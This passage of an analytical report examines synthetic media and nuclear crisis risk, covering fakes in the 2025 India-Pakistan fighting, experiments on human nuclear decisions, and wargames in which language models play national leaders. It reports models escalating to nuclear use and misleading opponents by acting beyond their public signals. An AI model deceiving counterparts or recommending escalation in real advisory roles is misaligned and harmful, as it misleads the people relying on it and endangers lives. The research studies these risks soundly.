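The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is the best test so far of synthetic media in a crisis between nuclear-armed states. On 22 April, gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India accused Pakistan of organising the attack, which Pakistan denied. On 7 May, India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir, and the two countries exchanged missile, drone and artillery fire until a ceasefire on 10 May. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) calls the conflict their most serious military crisis in decades and describes "unprecedented levels of mis- and disinformation".

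Much of the false content described spectacular victories. One claim that India had destroyed the port of Karachi received two million views on X, according to *Missiles and misinformation* by ISD, a research group that studies online extremism and disinformation. ISD also found that some false claims reached national news media, whose coverage made the original posts more believable. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War Between India and Pakistan* (2025) examined 437 false posts on X, of which 179 came from verified accounts and only 73 carried a warning, according to press accounts of the study.

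In the best-documented deepfake, Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, the Pakistani military's chief spokesman, appeared to admit that India had shot down two Pakistani fighters. The Express Tribune's *No, DG ISPR did not admit loss of JF-17 jets* debunked the video. Alt News' *News outlets first publish then delete reports based on fake video* (2025) describes how Indian fact-checkers noticed that the lip movements did not match the words and traced the footage to a December 2024 press conference. By then, several news outlets had reported the admission as fact.

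These fakes could hardly mislead Pakistan's commanders, who could count their own aircraft and look at their own port. The fakes were more likely to mislead Indian viewers, who might think their side was winning easily and see no reason to stop. Such public pressure belongs to the indirect route. It did not prevent a ceasefire on the fourth day, and there is no good evidence of how much it affected the Indian government.

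Officials also spread false or doubtful claims. According to the Stimson Center, Pakistan's government made many unsubstantiated claims and a few that appear fictitious, such as an allegation that Indian missiles aimed at Pakistan had landed near the Indian city of Amritsar. India was more restrained, but it claimed without evidence to have shot down Pakistani aircraft and refused to say whether it had lost any of its own. A foreign government would take such statements more seriously than an anonymous video.

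#### A foreign minister and a fake front page

At least one senior official repeated a claim from a fake newspaper front page that was probably made with AI. On 15 May, after the ceasefire, Pakistan's foreign minister Ishaq Dar told the Senate that Britain's *Daily Telegraph* had called the Pakistan Air Force "the undisputed king of the skies". Geo Fact Check's *Ishaq Dar cites fabricated article regarding Pakistan Air Force* found that the newspaper had published no such article and the front page appeared to be AI-generated. Full Fact's *Fake Telegraph cover praising Pakistan Air Force spreads online* confirmed with the *Telegraph* that the headline was not in its archives, but said only that AI "may" have produced the image.

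The evidence that Dar repeated a forgery is stronger than the evidence that AI made it. He may have believed it, or he may have found it too useful to check. The forgery came too late to affect any decision during the fighting, and it contained nothing alarming. But a flattering fake can still be dangerous, because a government that overestimates its air force may take greater risks in the next crisis.

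#### Rumours of a strike on a nuclear site

More dangerous rumours concerned Kirana Hills, a site in Pakistan with nuclear installations. Indian news channels speculated that India had hit it, and a forged Pakistani government letter then announced a radiation leak. *Fake Letter Claims Radiation Leak In Pakistan* (Alphonso, 2025) found that the letter was full of spelling mistakes and named a department that did not seem to exist. Pakistan's climate ministry denied issuing it, according to the Digital Rights Foundation's *Viral claims of radiation leak in Pakistan are false*.

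A real strike on nuclear weapons or their storage sites could make a government fear that it was about to lose its arsenal, which is one of the strongest motives for using nuclear weapons first. In this case, Pakistan's officers could inspect the site themselves, and India's director general of air operations denied hitting it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, also said that no Pakistani nuclear facility had leaked radiation, as The Week's *No radiation leak from any nuclear facility in Pakistan IAEA* (2025) reported. But the IAEA said this on 15 May, five days after the fighting ended and too late to calm anyone during the crisis.

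#### Contradictory nuclear signals from officials

The clearest nuclear signal of the four-day conflict came from Pakistan's military. On the morning of 10 May, after Pakistan had launched an operation against India, the military announced that the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority. Defence minister Khawaja Asif then said that no meeting had taken place and none was planned (The Kathmandu Post, *Pakistan minister denies nuclear body meeting after offensive launched on India*, 2025). He also called the nuclear option "a very distant possibility" (To Vima, *India Pakistan clash intensifies as missiles fly nuclear meeting ruled out*). Akhtar (2026), in *Stability under Pressure*, confirms that Pakistan did not convene the authority, despite early reports and rumours.

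An Indian analyst that morning had two official statements that contradicted each other. Both were genuine, so deepfake-detection software would not have flagged either. The military may have intended the announcement as a warning, perhaps to bring in American mediators, or the contradiction may have come from confusion within the government. Either way, the announcement shows that an authentic message can be as hard to interpret as a fake one.

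The Stimson Center found less overt nuclear signalling in May 2025 than in many earlier crises between India and Pakistan. In *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, McClafferty (2026) reached a similar conclusion from interviews with 30 Indian and Pakistani experts, former diplomats and former officers. The interviewees thought that neither country had much incentive to use nuclear weapons first, and that both could control escalation. McClafferty argues that this confidence encouraged both governments to take greater conventional military risks.

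The interviews are fairly good evidence that fakes did not persuade people close to government that a nuclear attack was imminent. They are weaker evidence that the crisis was safe, because the interviewees already knew how it had ended and had not made the decisions themselves. McClafferty uses a theory by the political scientists Mark Bell and Julia McDonald, in which leaders can control a crisis only if they interpret each other's signals accurately, keep decisions centralised and have enough warning time. False information undermines the first condition. The Stimson Center found that each side's actions sometimes surprised the other, so confidence that escalation could be controlled may have been partly mistaken.

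The most important disagreement was over who was behind the Pahalgam attack, and it also did not depend on synthetic media. India's leaders believed that Pakistan was responsible, while Pakistan claimed that India had staged the attack as an excuse for war. The two governments used American diplomacy and a hotline between their directors-general of military operations to end the fighting, and neither channel required anyone to trust a video.

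### The unconfirmed recording of a nuclear alert

In Modern Diplomacy's *How AI-Powered Disinformation Could Ignite a Nuclear Crisis in South Asia*, the doctoral researcher Adan Mirza writes that people widely shared fake audio of a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert after India struck Pakistan's Nur Khan airbase on 10 May 2025. If this account is accurate, the audio would be more important than the other fakes from that month, because it falsely signaled a nuclear alert while two nuclear-armed states were fighting.

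Mirza does not name a source for the recording or identify the commander. *The Algorithm and the Bomb* (Nazir and Imtiaz, 2026) repeats the claim and adds that the recording spread faster than any intelligence service could verify it. Its links for that passage lead back to Mirza's article, so it is not independent confirmation. A targeted search found no fact-check or first-hand report of the recording.

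The recording may still have existed, since people share audio in private messaging groups that fact-checkers cannot see. But Mirza describes it as widely shared, and fact-checkers in both countries were debunking far less alarming material, including the video in which Chaudhry "admitted" losing two aircraft. Mirza or an earlier source may have confused that video with a nuclear alert, or combined it with the real announcement about the National Command Authority on the same day. Until someone produces the recording or a contemporary report of it, Mirza's account is poor evidence that a synthetic nuclear alert affected the crisis.

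Other fakes did mention nuclear war. Full Fact's *Video of Donald Trump talking about India and Pakistan is a deepfake* examined a clip in which Trump appeared to accuse India of breaking the ceasefire and to warn of a nuclear conflict that might involve Russia. Somebody had made the clip by altering footage of a September 2020 news conference. Indian and Pakistani officials could have checked with the White House, and there is no sign that any of them acted on the clip.

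### The Iran conflicts of 2025 and 2026

Iran has no nuclear weapons, so its conflicts with Israel and the United States could lead to nuclear use in fewer ways than a conflict between nuclear-armed states could. Most obviously, Israel or the United States could use nuclear weapons first, or another nuclear-armed state could become involved. Some of the AI-made content from these conflicts concerned these possibilities.

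The United States attacked three Iranian nuclear sites on 21 June 2025. The next day, an account on X posted a video of lightning striking a plume of smoke and called it "the surest sign that the explosion was indeed nuclear". *False war imagery flooded social media after US attack on Iran* (Tuquero, 2025) traced the video to a YouTube channel that had uploaded it on 18 June with the caption "ai video". One digital forensics specialist told BBC Verify that this was the first conflict in which people had used generative AI at scale. Many other posts used old footage or clips from video games.

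A fake nuclear explosion can frighten the public, but it is unlikely to fool a major power, which has sensors to detect a real one. A fake threat is harder to disprove. During the same conflict, an AI-generated video falsely showed Pakistan threatening Israel with a nuclear attack, according to Daily Pakistan's *No, Pakistan didn’t threaten Israel with Nuclear Attack*. In 2016, the roles were reversed, and a made-up threat was attributed to Israel. Daily Pakistan blamed Indians and Israelis for the video, but the origin of such material is usually hard to establish.

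Pakistan appeared in another fake during the 2026 war. Geo Fact Check's *Video claiming to show Trump warning Pakistan over US-Iran tensions* examined a video in which Trump seemed to warn Pakistan to stay out of the war and to say that its army was "already on high alert". The forger had used footage of a press conference from May 2025. The post had about 78,000 views when Geo checked it, a small audience compared with those for fakes during the previous year's fighting. But a real statement by an American president about Pakistan's alert level would matter to an analyst looking for signs of Pakistani involvement.

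A picture from the same war supposedly showed a spy satellite brought down by an Iranian missile. A nuclear-armed state might see a real attack on its satellites as preparation for a first strike. Full Fact's *Fake crash picture shared with false claims it shows satellite brought down* found that the image came from a video whose creator had labelled it AI-generated. Full Fact added that a real attack would probably have left a cloud of debris that governments and private companies could detect. The satellite's operator would also know at once whether it was still working.

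These fact-checks document what people posted and how many others saw it. They do not identify an official who believed the material or show whether nuclear posture changed during either conflict. Peter Singer has stated more broadly that American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-generated images and spread them. Dar's speech is consistent with that statement, but repeating an image is much less serious than moving nuclear forces because of it.

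### How little the absence of a launch proves

Public evidence becomes scarcer with each step from an online post to a nuclear decision. View counts are easy to find, but they don't show how many viewers believed a video, and some people share a video because they think it is ridiculous. Officials' beliefs become visible only when they speak, as Asif and Dar did. Nuclear posture is mostly secret, and historians still disagree about what Soviet leaders intended by their military movements in November 1983. If no change in posture is publicly known, there may have been no change, or it may not have been disclosed.

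The absence of a nuclear launch is more certain but, as with the Cold War false alarms, it provides little information about the risk. Suppose that every crisis has the same probability *p* of leading to a launch, and that the crises are independent. The probability that *n* crises all end without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A common way to find the highest plausible value of *p* is to ask which value would make such a quiet record only 5% likely:

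*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)*

Ten comparable crises without a launch are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true risk as high as about 26% per crisis (1 − 0.05^(1/10)).

| Crises without a launch | Highest risk per crisis compatible with the record |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 299 | 1% |

The 26% is an upper limit, not an estimate. Ten quiet crises would also be expected if the risk were one in a million, so the record cannot distinguish a risk that low from one near 26%. Arguing that the risk is low therefore requires other evidence, such as the strength of the safeguards.

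May 2025 was the sixth militarised crisis between India and Pakistan since they tested nuclear weapons in 1998, according to *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia* (Yusuf and Zeb, 2026). Six crises without a nuclear launch are compatible with a launch risk of up to 39% per crisis. Convincing synthetic media was widely available only in the last of them, and one crisis without a launch rules out almost no level of risk. Showing that the risk was below 1% would require 299 crises without a launch, which would take more than 1,300 years at the rate of six in 27 years.

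Real crises also differ in severity. The events of 2016 and 2018 were much less serious than four days of missile strikes, and counting such minor incidents would make the record look more reassuring than it is. The risk may also change over time. It could fall if governments learn from each crisis, or rise if leaders conclude from one safe outcome that they can go further next time.

Even a much longer historical record would be weak evidence about the effect of false information in particular, and an increase in risk too small to notice in that record could still have very large consequences. Suppose the risk of a launch is 1% per crisis and fakes double it to 2%. The chance of getting through ten crises without a launch would fall only from about 90% to 82%, so a record with no launches would be likely either way. Over fifty crises, however, the chance of at least one launch would rise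 from about 39% to 64%.

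## Experiments with human decision-makers

Researchers cannot tell from past crises what leaders would have done without a false report. Experiments give better evidence, because researchers can randomly assign different information to similar people and compare their choices. Most experiments on nuclear decisions use information that is true within the scenario, so they measure how people react to facts, not whether they notice a fake. The results are still relevant to disinformation, because people who believe a fake should react to it much as they would to a fact.

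### Forecasts of casualties

*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) reports in full the Iran survey that Slovic and Lin used in their October article. In September and October 2024, 2,957 American adults read a mock news story about the war and chose between continuing it and ending it with a nuclear strike. The researchers randomly varied how many American troops would die if the war went on and whether the strike would kill 100,000 or two million civilians.

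The forecast of American deaths had a large effect. Support for the strike that would kill 100,000 people rose from 13.8% when the story gave no number to 50% when the forecast was 40,000 American deaths. Support for the strike that would kill two million rose from 14.8% to 35.9%. Even when the forecast was 100 American deaths, more than a fifth of participants chose a nuclear strike. Each version of the story had roughly 200 readers, so any single figure could be off by about seven points, but chance cannot explain the 36-point rise in support for the smaller strike.

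Participants had no reason to doubt the forecast. In a real war, somebody would have to estimate losses from reports about the enemy's strength and plans, some of which an adversary or a third party could falsify. An inflated estimate might then make first use more acceptable even if nobody believed that missiles were on their way. Slovic and colleagues did not test this, and a president's staff would probably question a forecast that suddenly rose from 100 deaths to 40,000.

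Support for a strike also depended on the way true numbers were presented. A strike that cut expected American deaths from 20,000 to 12,000 won less support than one that cut them from 8,000 to zero, though both would save 8,000 soldiers.

Differences between participants were as large as the effect of the forecast. The survey asked about eight attitudes that the researchers considered punitive, such as support for the death penalty. Participants who held at least five of them were almost five times as likely to support a strike as those who held one or none. Republicans supported the smaller strike about twice as often as Democrats (43.5% versus 20.6%), but most of that gap disappeared among similarly punitive people. Karlsson-Larsson, Slovic and Peterson (2025) found ten distinct patterns in the reasons American participants gave for such choices, including deterrence, saving lives and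 retaliation. An average over thousands of people is therefore a poor guide to how one president would react.

### The list of options

Later in the survey, every participant chose again from a list with both strikes and the ground war. Slovic and Lin reported that total support rose to 40%, but the rise came only from people who had first seen the larger strike. In that group, 169 people who had preferred the ground war now chose the smaller strike. One of them hated thinking this way but found the option "kind of like a bargain".

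Among people who had first seen only the smaller strike, adding the larger strike to the list raised total support only from 31.6% to 32.2%, and support for the smaller strike fell slightly. An adviser would therefore gain little by simply adding an extreme option to a president's list, but might gain more by presenting the extreme option first and offering a smaller one afterwards.

Some of the jump to 40% needs no psychological explanation, because a person can consistently accept 100,000 deaths to end a war and reject two million. But by the end both groups were choosing from the same list, and their support for a strike still differed by about eight points. Since the researchers assigned people to the groups at random, that gap is a fair measure of how much the earlier question influenced the later choice.

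Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, studied how people's choices change when the list of options includes not launching. According to Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*, more participants declined to launch when the list told them they could. Some who would otherwise have picked the option with the fewest deaths preferred not to launch. Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente add in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons* that most people chose some form of retaliation when the list omitted "no launch". Neither account gives the number of participants or the size of the effect, so only its direction is clear.

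Weiner and Moritz Kütt, a researcher at the University of Hamburg, also built The Nuclear Biscuit, a virtual-reality simulation that puts the user in the place of a president with about 15 minutes to respond to an incoming attack. They collected data in late 2021 from Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security (SGS). According to an SGS seminar notice, the results of one experiment and two controlled observations cast doubt on whether a president would weigh costs and benefits as American nuclear policy assumes. The notice gives no figures. This simulation comes closest to the conditions of launch under attack and would be a natural setting in which to test the effect of a fake.

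### What officials believe the public wants

The indirect route includes public pressure, and some experimental evidence suggests that officials respond to it. Between October 2024 and January 2025, 103 members of the British parliament and 826 American and British government employees imagined they were national security advisers. In one scenario, Iran had killed thousands of their country's troops with chemical weapons. Some versions of an intelligence memo cited a poll in which 81% of the public supported a nuclear response, and in others 81% opposed it.

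| Participants | Likely to advise a nuclear strike if the public opposed it | Likely to advise one if the public supported it |
|---|---|---|
| American government employees | 34% | 57% |
| British government employees | 26% | 42% |
| British members of parliament | 19% | 35% |

The difference among members of parliament narrowly missed statistical significance, probably because there were few of them. The poll made less difference, about 9 to 11 points, when North Korea had already used nuclear weapons. Public opinion also affected what participants expected of a foreign leader. Among the American employees, 82% thought India's prime minister would probably favour nuclear retaliation against Pakistan if the Indian public supported it, compared with 61% if the public opposed it.

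A campaign of fake accounts could make a population look more warlike than it is, both to its own government and to an adversary. In the experiment, though, the poll came in a classified memo from the head of national intelligence. Officials might give much less weight to many angry posts, and a government can check the public mood with its own poll if it has a few days.

### Fear of losing control of the weapons

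False or uncertain information can also concern a state's own forces. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used a wargame with 580 players to study how cyber threats to nuclear command systems affect a crisis. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes the players as military officers, government officials and academics with relevant experience. They played in small groups, each acting as a national leadership. A handout told each group whether its own command system was vulnerable, and some groups held a cyber exploit, a means of attacking the enemy's system.

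One hypothesis was that leaders who doubted their own command system would strike first, before they lost the ability to strike. In the games, however, Schneider and colleagues found that fear and uncertainty about cyber vulnerabilities created no immediate incentive to strike first. Confidence may be more dangerous than doubt. Schwartz and Horowitz report that in one scenario, 11% to 21% of the groups that held an exploit launched a nuclear attack. Schneider and colleagues call their design quasi-experimental, so some of the differences may come from who was in each group.

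Groups raised the alert level much more often than they used nuclear weapons. In the game's first scenario, 38 of 115 groups put nuclear forces on alert and none used them. In the second, 79 of 97 groups raised the alert level and nine used nuclear weapons. If real leaders behave similarly, they will usually respond to worrying information first by changing the readiness of their forces, which the other side can detect.

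Other players responded to the cyber threat by wanting to let algorithms decide when to retaliate. Schneider told the journalist Ross Andersen, in *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, that this happened in many games among players who feared a breakdown of command. They rarely explained how such a system would work or whether anyone could build it before the crisis ended. Andersen writes that former heads of state, foreign ministers and senior NATO officers have played the game, but they cannot have been typical, since the average age was under 50 in 92 of the 115 groups. Wanting to automate retaliation is troubling even in less senior players, because an automatic system would remove the person who might notice that a warning made no sense.

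### Threats of automatic launch

The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system during the Cold War, known as Perimeter or Dead Hand, to guarantee nuclear retaliation. If the system detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and had lost contact with the leadership, it would pass launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a bunker. Schwartz and Horowitz asked whether automation could also make a state's threats more believable, on the theory that a computer would carry out a suicidal threat that a person might abandon.

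Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft there. The rest of the scenario had two versions. In both, Putin explicitly threatened a nuclear strike. In the ordinary version, he would decide whether to launch. In the automated version, an AI system would launch at least one nuclear weapon if Russia's warning sensors detected NATO missiles or aircraft. Members of parliament read both versions, and each member of the public read one.

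| British participants | Belief that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO defied the automated threat | Willingness to defy the automated threat |
|---|---|---|
| 800 adults, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher than for the ordinary threat | Lower: 20% strongly opposed defying it, against 10.9% for the ordinary threat |
| About 1,060 adults, February 2024 | Higher | No significant difference |
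| 117 members of parliament, October 2024 | No significant difference (39.1% against 38.5%) | Slightly lower, by 0.18 on a seven-point scale |

In the 2023 survey, the public also thought an automated system was about 13 points more likely to launch by mistake. Members of parliament saw no significant difference.

Based on these results, Schwartz and Horowitz warned in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (August 2026) that states may be tempted to automate nuclear launch to coerce others, even though doing so would be "incredibly dangerous". In their summary of the experiment, automation made Russia's threats more believable and respondents more willing to back down. Only the 2023 sample showed both effects clearly. Among the members of parliament, the group closest to real decision-makers, automation did not make the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledged in their 2025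 paper that this finding suggests the incentive to automate is "somewhat limited".

The scenario also removed a serious practical obstacle by telling participants that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on. A real target would have to work out whether the threat was a bluff, and software does not show up in satellite images. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that such uncertainty could weaken the threat. A government could also try to get the benefit of an automated system by forging evidence that it had one.

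Another objection is that the experiment measured how a target would respond to the threat, not whether any leader would give up the launch decision. Peter Singer argues that authoritarian leaders are especially unwilling to do so, which applies directly to Putin. If a state did build the system in the scenario, the system's safety would depend entirely on its sensors. The alarm that Petrov judged to be false, which was triggered by reflected sunlight, could have led straight to a launch under such a system.

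### Trusting machines and believing falsehoods

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a computer's output too much and to stop checking it. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied it with 9,000 adults in nine countries, who were asked to identify aircraft, sometimes with advice from a person or an AI system. Participants who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. A leader who uses AI tools every day without having studied how they fail could well be among those most likely to rely on them too much.

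This seems to conflict with the British public's fear that an automated launch system would make mistakes. But people may distrust a machine that fires weapons and still trust one that identifies an aircraft or summarises a report. Trust in machines that supply information matters more for false information, because a summary can pass on a falsehood without showing its source.

A much larger body of research deals with false information in ordinary life. Allred, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-Making Amid Information-Based Threats in Sociotechnical Systems*, reviewed it, and several of the findings are relevant to a crisis:

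- People tend to believe what they hear, and repetition makes a claim seem truer.
- A false claim can go on influencing later judgements after someone has corrected it.
- Warnings and careful deliberation help people to recognise falsehoods, while strong emotion makes them more vulnerable.
- Teams that have to share information make worse decisions when they deliberate remotely than when they meet in person.

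Claims that continue to influence people after being corrected are a particular problem for officials who rely on fact-checking. A report that analysts retracted on Monday might still affect how an officer interprets an ambiguous signal on Wednesday. The finding about remote teams is also concerning because the American launch conference is held by telephone and video.

Allred and colleagues also identify the main weakness of this research, which is that most studies ask participants whether a headline is true but do not measure what they would do next. People can act in ways that don't match their beliefs. In one study, participants deliberately shared 16% of the headlines they had identified as false. An official could similarly act on a report they doubted if ignoring it seemed riskier.

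### The missing experiment

None of these experiments showed officials or officers a fabricated video or conflicting reports during a simulated nuclear crisis. Doing so would be the most direct test of the argument that social media cannot trigger a launch. Researchers could give every group the same crisis and randomly vary whether players see a convincing fake and whether a warning sensor gives a false alarm. If the argument is right, the fake should have little effect on launch decisions while the sensors detect nothing. The Bayesian example suggests that the fake would matter more when an alarm sounds, and that alert levels might change with or without an alarm.

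Cost is one likely obstacle. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from a rate *p₁* to a rate *p₂*, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need roughly this many groups for each version of the game:

*n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²*

In the second scenario of the cyber wargame, about 9% of groups used nuclear weapons. If a fake doubled this to 18%, detecting the effect would take about 220 groups with the fake and 220 without it. At five players per group, that is some 2,200 people, nearly four times as many as Schneider and colleagues recruited. Effects on alerts are easier to detect because alerts are more common. If a fake doubled the share of groups raising the alert level, from 33% to 66%, about 32 groups for each version would be enough. A wargame of realistic size could therefore detect a large effect on alert levels, but finding no effect on nuclear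 use would be only weak evidence that there is none.

### From volunteers to presidents

Ordinary people and leaders often respond to experiments in the same way. Schwartz and Horowitz cite the political scientist Joshua Kertzer, who compared 162 paired experiments on elites and the public. In over 98% of them, the effect ran in the same direction for both groups, and in almost 90% it was similar in size. Nuclear questions may be an exception, since several studies of them have found large gaps between elites and the public. The British experiments also found a gap. A majority of the public thought Putin would carry out an explicit nuclear threat, while members of parliament put the chance at about 40%.

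Experiments leave out much of a real decision, even when the participants are elites. Nobody dies if a participant chooses the wrong option, and people taking an online survey have no staff to consult. A president could ask staff where a video came from, whether any sensor data support it and what the other government says. The share of participants who support a strike is therefore not an estimate of the chance that a president would order one.

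Real conditions could also make mistakes more likely. An article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs by one of the researchers behind the Iran survey argues that expertise does not protect people from these biases, and that pressure, tight deadlines and complicated menus of options can amplify them. The finding that deliberation helps people recognise falsehoods also suggests this, because a launch decision leaves so little time to deliberate.

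Staff can expose a forged report if they have time, but they are less able to change a president's reaction to accurate figures. In the Iran survey, the order of the options changed participants' choices even though the figures they saw were accurate. That survey concerned first use in a slow conventional war, where a president would have days to consult. There is much less evidence from human participants about decisions under missile attack, when staff would have the least time to check anything.

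## Nuclear crises simulated with language models

Detecting a modest effect on nuclear use in a wargame would take thousands of human players. Language models can play hundreds of games in a few hours, so several researchers have put them in the place of national leaders. In these simulations the model itself makes or recommends the decision, and it might recommend a nuclear strike even if everything it has read is true. This danger differs from that of false posts on social media, which mislead people into making bad decisions.

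The use of language models to simulate nuclear crises dates from 2024, when Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had five models run invented countries for *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

### The King's College London tournament

In the best-known study, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, February 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

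On every turn, each model assessed the situation and its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could see the other's move before choosing. The actions came from a ladder of 30 options. The models received a description of each option but not its numerical value.

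| Part of the ladder | Options | Hidden values |
|---|---|---|
| Concessions, from symbolic gestures to complete surrender | 8 | −95 to −5 |
| Return to pre-crisis positions | 1 | 0 |
| Diplomatic, economic and conventional military pressure | 11 | 3 to 100 |
| Nuclear signals, deployments, tests and threats | 4 | 125 to 350 |
| Nuclear strikes on military targets | 3 | 450 to 725 |
| Threats to destroy cities | 2 | 850 and 950 |
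| Strategic nuclear war: an attack on the capital and population centres | 1 | 1,000 |

The side that chose the higher option gained territory, roughly in proportion to the gap between the two choices, and a big enough territorial lead won the game. Once a model chose a nuclear option, there was a 5–15% chance of an accident that moved its action one to three steps up the ladder. The opponent saw the resulting action but not that it was an accident.

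### What the 95% counts

Many reports of the study said that AI had used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Payne gives that figure, 20 of the 21 games in each case, for two different results: both sides at least signalled that they might use nuclear weapons, and at least one side reached 450 or higher on the ladder, which Payne calls tactical use. King's College London's own announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), gives the first result in its headline and the second in a quotation from Payne. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* reported the second as at least one detonation in 20 of the 21 games.

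That figure may be slightly too high, because the two threats to destroy cities also count as "450 or higher" although they involve no nuclear strike. Payne mentions three occasions when a model made such a threat before anyone had crossed the tactical threshold. If these came in three separate games and no strike followed, the true figure would be 17 of 21 games, or 81%, which is still very high.

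The 95% is also a share of games, not of decisions. The forum post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* points out that no model chose tactical use or anything above it in more than 11% of its moves. Both figures can be true because each game offered many chances to escalate. An average game had two players and about 16 turns, so about 31 choices. If each choice had an independent 9% chance of reaching 450, the chance of at least one doing so in a game would be 1 − 0.91³¹, or about 95%.

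Strategic nuclear war was much rarer. The next table gives the share of each model's 14 appearances in which it reached each level, counting both sides when a model played itself.

| Model | Nuclear signal or higher | Tactical use or higher | Threat to destroy cities or higher | Strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
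| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column represents three cases. Two were GPT-5.2's, which had chosen a final warning in one and a campaign of tactical strikes in the other, but the accident rule turned both into all-out war. Only Gemini deliberately chose strategic nuclear war, and it did so once.

### Why the models escalated

No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was to return to pre-crisis positions, which made up about 7% of choices. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear moves.

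Deadlines seemed to affect escalation strongly. GPT-5.2 reached tactical nuclear use in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline, so testing it only in open-ended games would have made it look cautious. Payne suggests that its training, which rewards answers that human raters approve of, had made it reluctant to escalate, but that this reluctance gave way when defeat was certain.

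However, the games with deadlines also had more alarming stories. In one, the prompt told leaders that defeat would destroy their government and that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the deadline's effect from the story's.

Another of the tournament's scenarios came closest to testing false information. The prompt included a warning that, according to intelligence reports, the opponent was preparing a massive nuclear strike and might launch within hours, and that whoever struck first would probably survive. Both sides received this warning regardless of what the other was actually doing. In a game against Gemini, Claude wrote that its intelligence had "significant gaps" and began by returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions. In a game against GPT-5.2, Gemini launched an all-out attack on the fourth turn, writing that the window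 for pre-emptive action was closing, a phrase taken almost word for word from the prompt. One game each is too few to rank the models, but they show that an unverified warning can lead one model to hold back and another to attack.

The models also misled each other. At low levels of conflict, Claude's actions usually matched its public signals, but most of its nuclear moves went further than it had announced. Gemini twice dismissed GPT-5.2's nuclear warnings as bluffs shortly before GPT-5.2 attacked.

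The rules of Payne's game may explain much of the escalation. Players gained territory by choosing a higher option than their opponent, and accidents could only make an action more severe. According to the forum post, the 21 games had 46 accidents. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a small test of this explanation at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. AI players faced a border crisis between two nuclear powers. They avoided war when they set their own aims, even after one side received new tactical weapons, but used nuclear weapons when the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. The researchers ran each version only a few times. They also let players write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, so they cannot say which difference from Payne's game mattered.

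Another explanation is the models' training data. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that published writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, with much less on how to accept a defeat or end a war. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence depends on it, and leaders' private doubts seldom reach the training data. Both this explanation and League and Dawson's could be true, since a model trained mostly on writing about coercion may need only a goal and a score to start using coercion.

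### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, tested eight models as advisers instead of leaders. It used 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. Of these, 76 were about escalation in a crisis, and the rest were about arms control, building nuclear weapons, and stopping other states from building them. The researchers varied which country the model was advising, added sentences to some prompts, and asked each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

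In the escalation scenarios, the model recommended one of five actions: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The share of answers in which models chose either nuclear option ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 to 23% for GLM-4.7, both Chinese models. Almost all of these answers recommended threats. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

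These results appear to contradict Payne's, even though both studies tested GPT-5.2, partly because the benchmark counted answers while Payne counted games. A model that chose nuclear use 2% of the time would do so at least once in nearly half of games with 31 independent choices. Payne's game also rewarded escalation, while the benchmark had no score to win.

The models often changed their answers when a prompt was repeated. All five runs matched on only 43% of the escalation prompts, with rates ranging from 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 24% of the prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who wanted support for a nuclear threat could therefore sometimes get it by asking again. But Gemini, the most consistent model, also recommended nuclear use most often.

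The answers also depended on the details of the prompt:

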